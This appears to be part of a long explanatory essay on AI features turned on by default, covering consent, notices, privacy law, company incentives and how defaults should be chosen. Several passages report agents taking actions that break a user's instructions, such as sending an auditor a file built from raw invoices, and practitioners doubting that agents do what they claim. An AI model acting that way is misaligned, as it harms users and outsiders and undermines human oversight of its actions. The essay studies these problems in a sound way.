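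Administrators can hear about most of these changes by subscribing to the supplier's notices. GitHub's *Preparing for new features and models*, for example, recommends following its changelog. But a subscription doesn't help if the important sentence is under the wrong heading, as with chat retention, or if the supplier edits the notice later. Microsoft revised its notice about the document agents five times in three months, and GitHub spread its latest model retirements over three posts in five days. Someone has to read the full text, not just the titles, and a second person should cover holidays.

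Before a wide release, the company should test the feature in one group. With Copilot, it can choose "Let organizations decide" and enable the feature in a single organisation. For the cloud agent, it can directly select which organisations get access. The test group should include people who didn't ask for the feature as well as volunteers.

A feature being tested in one organisation can spread beyond it. An engineer who also belongs to another organisation may use it in both, and employees with licences directly from the enterprise follow their own setting. If one of these people causes an incident, the company may not realise that it was connected to the test. The test results may also no longer apply once the supplier replaces the model behind the feature.

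Finally, the company should record who made each decision and why. Makhana Mornings distinguishes the project lead, who can explain why a team needs a feature, from the administrator, who has the authority to allow it. It recommends recording both, along with the person who will revisit the choice. The record should also include the date and the supplier's definition of the setting at the time, so that the company can tell if the meaning of "Enabled" later changes.

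GitHub also advises companies to limit who can change policies and to monitor the audit log for changes. An audit log is useful for showing that an administrator switched a feature on, but it may not show that the supplier did so by changing a default. Administrators should therefore compare the account's settings with the written record after every announced change.

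## Telling users and getting their consent

Administrators can check their settings against a written record, but people who use an assistant at home usually know only what the company tells them. After a default change, the company may claim that it notified users, that they understood the change, or that they agreed to it, and each claim needs different evidence.

To show that it notified people, a company needs a record that the message reached them before the change took effect. A log of sent emails is weak evidence, because many people won't have opened them. To show that people understood, the company has to ask them what the feature can do and check their answers. To show that they agreed, it needs a deliberate act by each user, a record of the wording they saw, and a default that kept the feature off if they did nothing.

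People can consent to a privacy policy without understanding it. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents scrolled through the app's privacy policy in one of six designs and took a six-question quiz that required five correct answers to pass. In the three designs that let parents consent whatever their score, 97.3 percent of those who failed consented anyway, and a log of their clicks would not have distinguished them from parents who gave informed consent.

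Only 41.7 percent of parents passed on the first attempt with the most successful design, which added a short illustrated recap. No design clearly beat plain text on that attempt. When parents who failed could review the material and try again, about two-thirds improved their score. Parents deciding about a real app might read more carefully, but they wouldn't have to scroll to the end.

### What people know about the features they have

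In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 96 percent of US adults said they knew at least a little about AI. Far fewer people know about particular settings. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 53.8 percent did not know that companies could use their data to improve a model, and only 14.1 percent knew that they could opt out. The answers date from mid-2024 and concern training, so awareness of memory or agents today could be higher or lower. The survey also left out people who don't realise they use AI because it is built into another product, and a default change is most likely to surprise these people.

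Software practitioners may overestimate how well they understand their AI agents. Of 115 surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73 percent said they fully understood what their agents did. Yet 62.6 percent sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed, and almost half of the 18 practitioners interviewed earlier described their understanding as partial or absent. Asked about permission prompts, 47.7 percent said they read them carefully, while 20.6 percent said they approved by default.

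Companies' own descriptions can add to the confusion. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that about 95 percent happened without a direct command from the user. Around the same time, OpenAI told users on its help page, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". That is defensible if control means being able to delete a memory later, but a reader could easily think ChatGPT saves only what they ask it to.

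Help pages may not reach many people. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 students use Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser. The students had learned to write prompts by trial and error and from friends and social media, and none mentioned guidance from Microsoft. Product names don't help much either. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), several people could not work out what "Computer use" was, although it is a common name for letting an AI operate a computer.

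None of these studies compared what people believed their settings were with their actual settings. A company could do this cheaply by asking a random sample of users whether memory is on and checking the answers against their account settings.

### Interfaces that steer the choice

A notice can be accurate even when the design around it is misleading. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) documents how companies push AI features by giving them space at the expense of older, non-AI functions and by promoting AI in terms that make it harder to refuse. The paper catalogues these designs but does not measure how many people each one sways. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) argues that deception in AI products is shifting from visible tricks, such as a disguised button, to default settings and automated suggestions. If this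 is right, reviewers who check only for visible tricks will miss the deception in defaults and suggestions.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts, quotes complaints about two other problems. One person said their privacy settings reverted after every major update. Another, who wanted to keep their messages out of AI training, said the platform asked for screenshots proving that its models already held their personal information. These posts don't show how common the problems are, but a company can test for both before a release.

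### Gmail and Gemini

In November 2025, posts spread online claiming that Google had begun training Gemini on people's emails unless they turned off Gmail's "smart features". Google called the reports misleading and said that it had not changed anyone's settings, that smart features had existed for years, and that it did not train Gemini on Gmail content. The security company Malwarebytes, which had repeated the claim, corrected its article and said that Google's rewording of the settings had contributed to the misunderstanding.

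The posts had confused what Gemini can read with what Google uses for training, the same mix-up as with Gemini's past-chats setting. California Insider's *Google Sued for Allegedly Using Gemini AI Tool* quotes a company statement that Google does not use data from Workspace, its office apps, to train models "outside of Workspace without permission". The statement does not address whether Gemini can read people's emails to summarise them or answer questions.

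In *Thele v. Google*, a lawsuit filed that autumn, two users claimed that Gemini had once been opt-in for Gmail, Chat and Meet, and that Google had then turned it on by default and used it to track private communications. Google denied wrongdoing and replied that the users had not identified any of their communications that Google had accessed, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026).

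Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 because the users had not shown concrete harm. The lawyer Wen explains that the judge also refused to consider an order against Google, partly because the users could "eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature". The judge did not decide whether the users had consented, and allowed them to try again. Their amended complaint, the latest reported step in the case, accuses Google of turning Gemini on by default while presenting it as opt-in, according to MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026).

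The off switch protects only people who know about the feature, such as those who know enough to sue over it. Users would also struggle to show what Gemini read, because Google holds any record of that. A log that users could see would let them check, and if Gemini had read nothing, it would help Google show that.

### Alexa+ for Prime members

Alexa+ is a version of Amazon's voice assistant that runs on a language model and can complete tasks such as booking a restaurant. It was opt-in at first, but by 30 December 2025 Amazon was emailing Prime members to say that it would update their Echo speakers to Alexa+ and that this "won't require any action from you" (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Alexa+ was still in early access, Amazon's name for the preview.

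*Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* (Ticong, 2026) describes people caught off guard by the new voice. Some users did receive a message, which Vice quotes, so "without warning" is too strong for them. However, Amazon did not ask for their consent. In the message, it explained how to go back afterwards, by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+", but offered no way to decline beforehand. It also promised a "more delightful experience" without mentioning the most important change, which was that the assistant could now do more on the user's behalf.

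Users could easily go back to the original Alexa, but doing so may not have restored everything. Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* explains that when Alexa+ ends, the speaker returns to the original Alexa with Follow-Up Mode on, which keeps Alexa listening briefly after an answer so that the user can make another request without repeating its name. People who had kept the mode off would have to turn it off again. Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) also reports a single user's complaint about a flood of advertisements after going back.

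### Images from public Instagram accounts

On 7 July 2026, Meta released Muse Image, an image generator that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness in a picture. The dispute it caused was about likeness rather than autonomy, since the AI acted only on request. The case is still useful here because the person who needed to consent was not the user.

Meta did not tell people when somebody made an AI image of them, and anyone who objected had to opt out, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Many presumably learned about the setting from others. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA published instructions for opting out, and the actor Hannah Einbinder urged people on Instagram to opt out. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, quote the union's demand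 for "a clear and conspicuous opt-in".

Meta withdrew the function on 10 July. In a note added to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta said it had meant to let people control whether others could use their public content, but that the function had "missed the mark". People had made their accounts public so that others could see their photographs. Meta treated that choice as permission for strangers to make new pictures of them, which goes further beyond the user's original choice than carrying a memory setting over to a wider feature does.

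Meta reversed course in three days, much faster than Facebook did with Beacon, but it could not delete pictures that people had already downloaded. While the feature was still available, opting out did not remove existing images either, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026). A company planning a feature that affects other people should decide beforehand what it will do with the results if it has to withdraw the feature.

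### The law on defaults in Europe and the United States

Article 25(2) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to ensure that, by default, it processes only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data the company collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can see it.

The rule doesn't forbid default-on features, and whether it allows a particular one depends largely on how the company describes the feature's purpose. If the purpose is "answering the user's question", a summary of three years of chats is rarely necessary. If it is "giving personalised answers", the company can argue that the summary is necessary, although a regulator may reply that the user never asked for personalisation. The rule covers only the use of personal data, so it is much more relevant to memory than to auto-approval.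 An agent can delete a folder of code without processing anyone's personal data.

The EU's Court of Justice held in its *Planet49* ruling of October 2019 that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not valid consent. Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery whose entry page used such a box to get permission to store cookies on the visitor's device. The court reasoned that a visitor might not have read the text beside the box or even noticed the box. A default-on AI setting also stays on if the user does nothing, so a company can't use an unchanged setting as proof of consent under the GDPR.

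Companies can often avoid the problem by relying on a legal ground other than consent. The GDPR lists six grounds for processing personal data, and two of the other five matter most for AI products. A company may process data that it needs to perform its contract with the user, such as the text of the user's question. It may also process data when doing so is necessary for its "legitimate interests" and the person's own interests do not outweigh them. People can object to processing on this second ground, which makes it the natural one for an opt-out feature.

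The Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about Meta, that the contract ground covers only processing without which the company could not provide the main service. Weighing legitimate interests includes asking what people could reasonably expect, and it is difficult to argue that they expected a feature that didn't exist when they signed up. Information about health, religion or politics has extra protection and often requires explicit consent, and an assistant with memory will receive plenty of it. A company that relies on consent must be able to prove it, but Ma and colleagues note that this means showing only that the person was aware and agreed, not that they understood the terms.

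The United States has no general federal law requiring companies to have a legal ground for processing data or to set protective defaults, so they can mostly choose defaults as they like. However, regulators have imposed orders on some companies that misled users, and a few states don't recognise consent obtained through deceptive design. Users who object often have to sue under older laws against wiretapping and computer misuse. The plaintiffs in *Thele* failed at first because they could not show harm, whereas a European regulator can act against an unlawful default without showing that anyone's email was read.

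Consent can still decide a US case that gets past that stage. In June 2026, another California judge allowed wiretapping and privacy claims over Chrome's data collection to proceed because Google had not yet shown that users consented (Mealey's, *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google*, 2026). So a company that relies on an unread notice may have to defend it in the US years later.

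### People who never had a setting

When someone connects an assistant to their email, it can read what their doctor, sister and clients have written to them. These people didn't choose the setting, and most will never know it existed. The user's consent covers only the user's own data, so a company subject to the GDPR needs another legal basis for processing other people's data, usually legitimate interests. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities covers a user who reads a sister's email at home, but not the company whose assistant reads it.

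Notice is hardest to give where several people share a space. Pew Research Center found that about a third of Americans have a smart speaker. Amazon sent the Alexa+ notice to the Prime member, but a speaker in the kitchen also picks up the voices of children, guests and lodgers. A Consumer Reports reviewer chose a livelier Alexa+ voice, which the reviewer's wife disliked. A family can hear a new voice and discuss it, but they can't hear a change in what the assistant remembers. Household members can deactivate Alexa+ without affecting the account holder's subscription, which protects those who know about the option.

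*PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey about chatbots in group chats on services such as WhatsApp and Slack. Many participants underestimated what the bots could access, including deleted messages. Even those who knew usually kept using the bots because they were useful. People may have even less choice at work, where an employee who objects to an AI note-taker might have to leave the meeting.

A company can't ask everyone a user corresponds with for permission, but it can collect less information about them. A memory feature could leave out details about other people unless the user asks it to save those details. An agent that joins a call could announce itself, and one that sends an email could state that an AI wrote it. Some US states, including California, require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so the account holder's agreement may not be enough for a feature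 that records speech.

### From a changelog to an active choice

| Form of notice | What the company can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Changelog | It published the change on a certain date | Few users read changelogs |
| Email | It sent the message, and perhaps the user opened it | Reaches only the account holder, among many other emails |
| Banner in the product | The notice appeared on the user's screen | People can carry on working without reading it |
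| One-time prompt | The user responded before continuing | "OK" may only mean "go away" |
| Active choice | The user picked one of the options | They may not have understood it |

The forms are ordered by how hard they are to miss. Ma and colleagues cite security research in which warnings that interrupted people and required a response changed their behaviour more than warnings they could ignore. Timing also matters. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tested a panel that pointed out sensitive details as people were about to send them to a chatbot. People became more aware of what they were sharing, and they found and used existing privacy controls. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a participant said that such a panel had revealed "how much data I was feeding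 the chatbots without knowing it". Participants may have paid more attention than usual because they were in a study.

Only the last form reliably produces agreement. A one-time prompt can also produce it if closing the window leaves the feature off. Turning the feature on when the user closes the window repeats the mistake of Beacon's pop-up.

Stronger forms of notice and consent aren't always better, because they lose their effect with repeated use. A third of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a company that requires a choice about every new button will teach its users to click through. A changelog is enough for a redesigned menu. A feature that starts reading more of a person's information should come with at least a prompt. If a feature can act on other people or do something irreversible, the company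 should require an active choice, even though that takes up users' time.

### What a good notice would say

Suppose an email service has an agent that drafts replies, and the company wants it to send routine ones by itself. "Meet your smarter inbox" would be a useless notice. A better one might read:

> **Should the assistant send replies without asking you?**
>
> It can answer routine emails, such as meeting requests, in your name. You won't see these replies before they go out, and you can't take them back.
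>
> To write them, it reads all your email, including old messages and what other people have sent you. It will still ask before it agrees to pay for anything or writes to someone new.
>
> **[Keep asking me]  [Send routine replies]**
>
> If you close this window, the assistant will keep asking before it sends replies. You can change this at any time under Settings > Assistant.

The heading describes the change in permission, so that someone who reads only that line learns that the assistant may send email without showing it to them first. The notice doesn't use the words "agent", "autonomy" or the product's name. It mentions other people's messages because many users wouldn't think of them. The two buttons should be the same size and colour, and neither should be labelled "Recommended" unless the company has evidence that most people in the user's position are better off with that choice.

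The limits described in the notice have to match what the software does. If the limit to "routine" replies is only an instruction to a language model, the agent may sometimes send a reply that isn't routine, and the notice should say so. If the company later widens what counts as routine, it needs to ask users for consent again.

The company should test the notice on people who have never chosen a setting, since people who opted in to the preview already know the feature. It can show them the notice, take it away, and ask whether the assistant will check with them before accepting a meeting, whether it can read an email from five years ago, and what happens if they close the window. If half of them get the first question wrong, the company should rewrite the notice before it counts anyone's click as consent. It should ask another sample the same questions a month after release, because people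 may have forgotten the notice while the assistant is still sending their email.

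## Allowing for the company's incentives

The company behind that email assistant probably wants it to send replies by default, because more people would then use it and some would come to rely on it enough to keep paying. This preference influences which evidence the company collects and publishes, though it doesn't make the default wrong.

### What the company gains and what it pays

Turning a feature on by default adds users who would never have opened the settings, but whether this brings in more money depends on how they pay. Customers of Anthropic's API pay for the amount of text the model processes, so an agent that works longer earns Anthropic more. Subscribers pay a fixed price, so the extra work uses Anthropic's computing power without adding revenue unless they move to a more expensive plan. Anthropic made auto mode the default for subscribers about six weeks before API customers,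 an order that a company seeking usage fees would not have chosen.

More use also produces more data. Anthropic's study of flagged sessions drew only on accounts that had agreed to share data, but a default that leads to more sessions also gives the company more sessions from those accounts to study.

Companies also like to show investors that customers are adopting their AI. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Gets New Agentic Experiences, Copilot Cowork Preview, and More* quotes Microsoft as saying that the number of customers with more than 35,000 Copilot seats had tripled in a year. A seat is a licence for one employee, who may never open Copilot. Turning a feature on by default can produce an impressive adoption figure even faster.

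In June, Okemwa (2026) reported in *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus* that shareholders had sued Microsoft over what they called overly rosy claims about Copilot. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* describes a similar suit. These are only allegations, but they show that a company may have to defend its adoption figures in court.

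The company also has to pay for computing, customer support and sometimes lawyers. Anthropic took on one of these costs when it stopped charging subscribers for auto mode's classifier a week before the default changed, so subscribers did not pay for a check they hadn't chosen. Lost trust is harder to estimate in money, and it can affect other products, as when the Windows 10 upgrade gave people a reason to turn off security updates.

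The gains usually come first. A product team can see usage rise within a week, while a lawsuit may take a year to arrive, and someone else may have to handle it.

### What the usage figures can bear

Anthropic's figure of about 25 percent more pull requests comes from comparing people on its Team and Enterprise plans who use auto mode with people who don't. The users, or their administrators, had chosen the mode. Developers who already produced a lot of code had the most to gain from fewer prompts, so the people who switched may have been submitting more pull requests beforehand. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how auto mode would affect someone who gets it by default. A developer can also submit more pull requests without producing more code that anyone keeps.

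*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The figure covers all Claude Code usage, but it mostly confirms that removing prompts reduces interruptions. If Claude used to stop every two minutes, it would now stop every 18. That is a clear gain when the work is going well, but if Claude has misunderstood the task, it can spend 18 minutes on the wrong thing before anyone looks.

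Microsoft published its figures for Agent Mode in the same post that announced the new default. Microsoft said that over the previous month, "tries" per user per week in Excel had risen by 67 percent, retention of new users by 50 percent and the thumbs-up rate by 65 percent. The gains in PowerPoint were smaller, at 11, 36 and 25 percent.

Microsoft did not give starting values, the number of users or a comparison group. A 50 percent rise in retention could mean a rise from 10 to 15 percent or from 40 to 60. A "try" may also be a second attempt after the first failed, so an unreliable agent could score well on this measure.

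The mix of users may have changed too. On 15 April, a week before the announcement, Microsoft restricted Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint to people with a paid licence, according to Imperial College London's *Copilot Chat Changes* (2026). Suppose half of Excel's Copilot users had paid licences and made 10 tries a week, while the other half had none and made 2. The average would be 6. Once the unlicensed half lost access, it would rise 67 percent to 10, even though nobody used Copilot more. This probably explains little of Microsoft's figure, because the restriction applied for only about a week of the month and Microsoft may have counted only paying users. But readers can't rule it out without knowing who was counted.

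Even so, the figures are reasonable evidence that people who used the new Copilot liked it and came back to it.

### Competition over memory

Anthropic gave free users memory on 2 March 2026, when ChatGPT's free plan already offered it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reports that Anthropic was trying to keep new users after several days of "unprecedented demand". Anthropic also made it easier for them to import their history from other chatbots.

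Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* illustrates the commercial incentive: "You've spent months teaching another AI how you work." The longer an assistant has remembered someone, the more that person loses by leaving. A company therefore has a reason to turn memory on early, because a user who discovers the setting a year later has no stored memory to lose by switching.

Anthropic's import tool works against this. The user pastes a prompt from Anthropic into their old assistant, which writes out what it knows about them. They then paste the answer into Claude's memory settings. Google has a similar tool for Gemini. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Gemini can also import a whole chat history exported from ChatGPT or Claude, though this may take up to a day.

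If these tools work well, companies have less to gain from building up memories that users never asked for. Users also copy and paste their profile deliberately, which gives them a chance to read what the old assistant had concluded about them and correct any mistakes before they carry over to the new one.

Competition explains why Anthropic offered memory to free users, but not why it would turn memory on for them by default, as it probably did. It could have matched ChatGPT's free plan with memory that was off by default. There is a good commercial argument for turning it on, since users won't stay for a feature they never find, but that doesn't establish that the people who never looked for memory would have wanted it.

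### Copilot and the price of Microsoft 365

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced higher prices. The annual Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Subscribers with automatic renewal would pay the new price from their next renewal unless they acted.

A year later, Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft for allegedly misleading about 2.7 million Australian subscribers. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft's two emails and a blog post implied that subscribers had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. They could also switch to a "Classic" plan, which kept the old features and price without Copilot, but they could find this option only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next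 page.

If all 2.7 million customers had renewed for a year at the higher price, they would have paid between A$108 million and A$135 million extra. The real sum must be lower, because some people cancelled or found the Classic plan, and others would have willingly paid for Copilot.

Ten days after the suit, Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to almost three million Australians, Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion*. It acknowledged that its pricing and plans had been unclear. But it is fighting the case. The law firm Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) sets out Microsoft's defence, in which the company accepts that neither the emails nor the blog post mentioned the Classic plans.

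Microsoft argues that delivering new features is central to a subscription, so adding Copilot did not need separate consent. It describes Classic as a "retention offer" for people who were already leaving, and says a January 2025 blog post mentioned it. Maddocks thinks these arguments are unlikely to succeed. Even if subscribers expect software to change, a message that sets out their choices can mislead them by omitting the cheapest one.

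The case had no reported judgment, penalty or settlement by early December 2026. The maximum penalty for each breach can reach three times the benefit the company gained. A company that expects such a penalty can't treat a fine as a small cost of a profitable default. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, opened its own investigation in July 2026 and has made no finding (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026). In the UK, the annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without it (Stanciuc, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, 2026).

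The dispute is about what subscribers were charged, not what Copilot could do. From January 2025, subscribers could disable Copilot, but they had to change plans to pay the old price. Anyone judging a default should therefore check whether turning a feature off also stops the charge for it.

The ACCC says reports from consumers alerted it to the Classic plans, and it also drew on discussions on Reddit. A support team that had collected the same complaints could have warned Microsoft before the regulator sued.

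### Why A/B tests favour default-on

Turning a feature on by default usually increases its use. An A/B test can measure that increase accurately, but if the only requirement is that use goes up, almost any new default will pass. A company that adopts every default that passes will end up turning nearly everything on.

Rare and slow harms are already hard to catch in such a test. The test can also miss harms to people who aren't users, such as a client whose details an agent sent to the wrong person. That client is in neither test group and has no account from which to complain.

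Suppose a company tests an agent for four weeks on two groups of 100,000 people. The agent is on for 5,000 people in the opt-in group and 95,000 in the default-on group, and 15,000 more people use it in the default-on group. Each extra user is worth a combined $3 to the company and the user. During the test, 1 in 10,000 people who have the agent on causes or suffers a serious incident, which costs somebody $10,000. The opt-in group therefore has 0.5 incidents and the default-on group has 9.5, a difference of nine. Of those nine, six harm outsiders and two come to light months later, so the company hears about only one during the test.

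| Effect of the new default | What the company measures | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people using the agent | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Value of their use | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Extra incidents | 1 | 9 |
| Cost of the incidents | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Net result | $35,000 gain | $45,000 loss |

Nobody in this invented company behaved dishonestly, and the random assignment worked. The result is wrong because the test counted all of the gain but only a ninth of the harm. If each incident cost $4,000 instead, the default would produce a net gain of $9,000. The break-even cost is $5,000 per incident, but the company would calculate $45,000 from its own figures.

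Running the test for longer would catch the two late incidents but not the six that harmed outsiders. To find those six, the company has to give people without an account a way to report harm, and check a sample of what the agent sent or changed.

### When the company and its users want the same thing

Companies also profit from defaults that are good for people, so a commercial motive is only a reason to look harder at the evidence. For example, according to Anthropic, tiredness with permission prompts had been pushing engineers at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, towards skipping the checks altogether. Auto mode lets them work with as few interruptions as skipping the checks would, while a classifier still looks at risky commands. Anthropic gets longer sessions and Gusto gets a safeguard, and neither company gains at the other's expense.

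Gusto found that the classifier had blocked something in about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. Some of those blocks may have been false alarms, but engineers who skipped every check would have had no protection from the actions the classifier was right to block.

Anthropic chose the customers in Vorwerck's article, so the limits they put on auto mode are more informative than their enthusiasm for it. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all coding but approves each comment that Claude makes on a colleague's work. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. At Gusto, Chad Kunsman checks every action by hand when Claude is working on live systems.

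Even people who are happy to be quoted in Anthropic's publicity want to approve some actions themselves, mostly those that affect other people. Someone who gets auto mode by default starts without these personal exceptions.

### What a reviewer should ask for

Most figures companies publish would rise if users benefited, but they could also rise without any benefit to users. A reviewer needs a second figure that would differ between the two cases.

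| The company reports | What else could explain it | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| More people use the feature | The default itself | The share who choose it after a trial, with no option preselected |
| More tries per user | Repeated failures, or a change in who was counted | The share of results that the same users keep, before and after the change |
| More pull requests | Productive developers chose the mode | Code still in use a month later, with the starting mode assigned at random |
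| Longer runs without interruption | The agent asks less often when it should | How much of the work users had to undo or redo |
| Higher satisfaction | Mistakes that users haven't noticed | An independent check of a random sample of results |
| More customers on the dearer plan | They didn't know about the cheaper one | Renewals when the notice shows both prices |

A reviewer should also read the proposal that persuaded management to make the change. If it includes a forecast of extra subscriptions but no estimate of incidents, nobody has yet worked out whether the default is good for the people who will get it. The team should then estimate the incidents, including those that harm outsiders, and recalculate the benefit without the company's revenue. If the default is worthwhile only when that revenue is included, the company should keep the feature opt-in.

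## Weighing the costs of leaving features off

Keeping a feature opt-in also has drawbacks, mainly for people who don't know what they are missing. As a result, a company hears far fewer complaints about leaving a useful feature off than about turning on an unwanted one.

### The case for switching features on

When Microsoft turned Copilot on in Business Central, it argued that customers would no longer have to set it up. People miss features they would like because they never open the settings, and less expert users probably miss the most. The best evidence comes from pensions. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a large US financial company that, until November 1997, made new employees return a form stating whether they wanted to join its savings plan. The company then switched to a telephone system, which employees had to call if they wanted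 to join.

Three months into the job, 69 percent of the employees who had to answer had joined, compared with 41 percent of those who had to call. The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and to 5 points after three and a half years, so opt-in mostly delayed people who wanted to join. Among the callers, lower-paid employees took longer. The callers took 30 months to reach the rate the others reached in three months, and most of these AI features haven't existed for 30 months.

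This is a strong argument against hiding a useful feature in a menu, but the company got its result by asking people, without enrolling anyone automatically. A reminder might not be enough. At another company, Carroll and colleagues found that only 3.3 percent of people who filled in a survey about their retirement savings joined the plan in the next four months, about the same share as those who ignored it. A banner advertising an AI feature may do equally little unless the user has to answer it.

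Anthropic's approval-fatigue argument for auto mode has some independent support. In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviewers' approval rate for AI-written code rose by 14.5 percentage points, while the rate for human-written code in the same projects fell. Prompts can also lead people to turn them off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reaches a similar conclusion from its accident reports.

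But people might pay more attention to better prompts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers review an AI agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had said an auditor could receive only summary totals, but the agent asked to send the auditor a file it had built from raw invoices. A conventional prompt describes only the transfer, which looks harmless.

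Volunteers with conventional prompts approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5 percent. Those whose prompt spelled out the combined effect of those steps approved 24.2 percent, though the drop from 32.5 percent could be due to chance. The best design doubled the time per decision, from about 16 to 33 seconds, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

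At 100 prompts a day, the extra time would be 28 minutes. Developers also see dangerous requests far less often than these volunteers did, so their attention would probably slip more. Better prompts are therefore practical only if there are far fewer of them. Anthropic is right that many actions have to go ahead without a prompt, but the experiment is a good reason to keep prompts for the actions that matter most.

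Anthropic's tests also suggest that its classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do, but it protects few people if few choose it. That is a good reason to turn the classifier on by default, but auto mode also removes prompts. A company could separate the two by running the classifier on commands that users have already allowed with "don't ask again", and in sessions where they have bypassed permissions. Like silent security patches, this would make those users safer without giving any agent more freedom.

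Strict products may also lose users to careless ones. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) note that a cafeteria is unlikely to beat its competitors by serving healthy food that tastes terrible. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". If this developer moves to an agent with no checks, the stricter product's checks will no longer protect them.

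Still, someone who leaves because of prompts has noticed them, and the company could keep that person by making the prompts easy to turn off. People who never notice a default have no reason to leave over it. Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo, even argues that an off switch makes Firefox more attractive while other companies force AI on people, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so.

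Rare faults can also stay hidden when few people use a feature, but a staged rollout to a random sample can reveal them. Even a staged rollout is hard to justify if the harm is permanent, because the people affected can't get their files or money back.

### What makes a good default

Sunstein and Thaler give the example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take more of whatever comes first in line. Some dish has to come first, and every arrangement influences customers, so the manager may as well choose one that is good for them, provided the other dishes stay within easy reach. Sunstein and Thaler call this libertarian paternalism, which means guiding people's choices while leaving them free to choose differently.

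They recommend comparing the costs and benefits of each default. If that is too difficult, the planner can pick what most informed people would choose, require everyone to choose, or pick the default that the fewest people reject. Software companies may like the last method because they already have the figures, but it works badly when people don't notice the setting. If 5 percent of users would opt in and 4 percent would opt out, the method favours default-on by one percentage point, even though the other 91 percent would keep either setting.

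Carroll and colleagues worked out when requiring people to choose is better than any default. In their model, a person loses κ(*s* − *d*)² in every period they stay with the default, where *d* is the default savings rate, *s* is the person's ideal rate, and κ sets how much a mismatch hurts them. Changing the rate takes effort once, but the effort varies from day to day, so people wait for a convenient moment, and procrastinators wait too long. People far from their ideal rate act immediately and people close to it lose little, so the worst off can be those in between, whose loss never seems large enough to deal with today. An assistant's memory feature that annoys someone about once a week could affect them in the same way.

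In the model, a default near the middle works best when people have similar needs and procrastinate little. Active choice works best when their needs differ and they procrastinate a lot. Opt-in can be best when needs differ but procrastination is mild, because people who want nothing don't have to act and the others soon do. Carroll and colleagues add that a default works better when people know less than whoever sets it, as many employees do about investment funds.

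People disagree more about some AI agent actions than others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 98.1 percent of practitioners were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, though 61.7 percent would never grant access to sensitive data. They were more divided about deleting files, which 23.4 percent would never allow. Yan's participants also disagreed about actions outside the assigned task. Of the people who approved every action themselves, 88 percent let the agent phone the airport about a flight, but only 35 percent let it buy $12 travel insurance. Any default for the insurance would have been wrong for at least a third of them.

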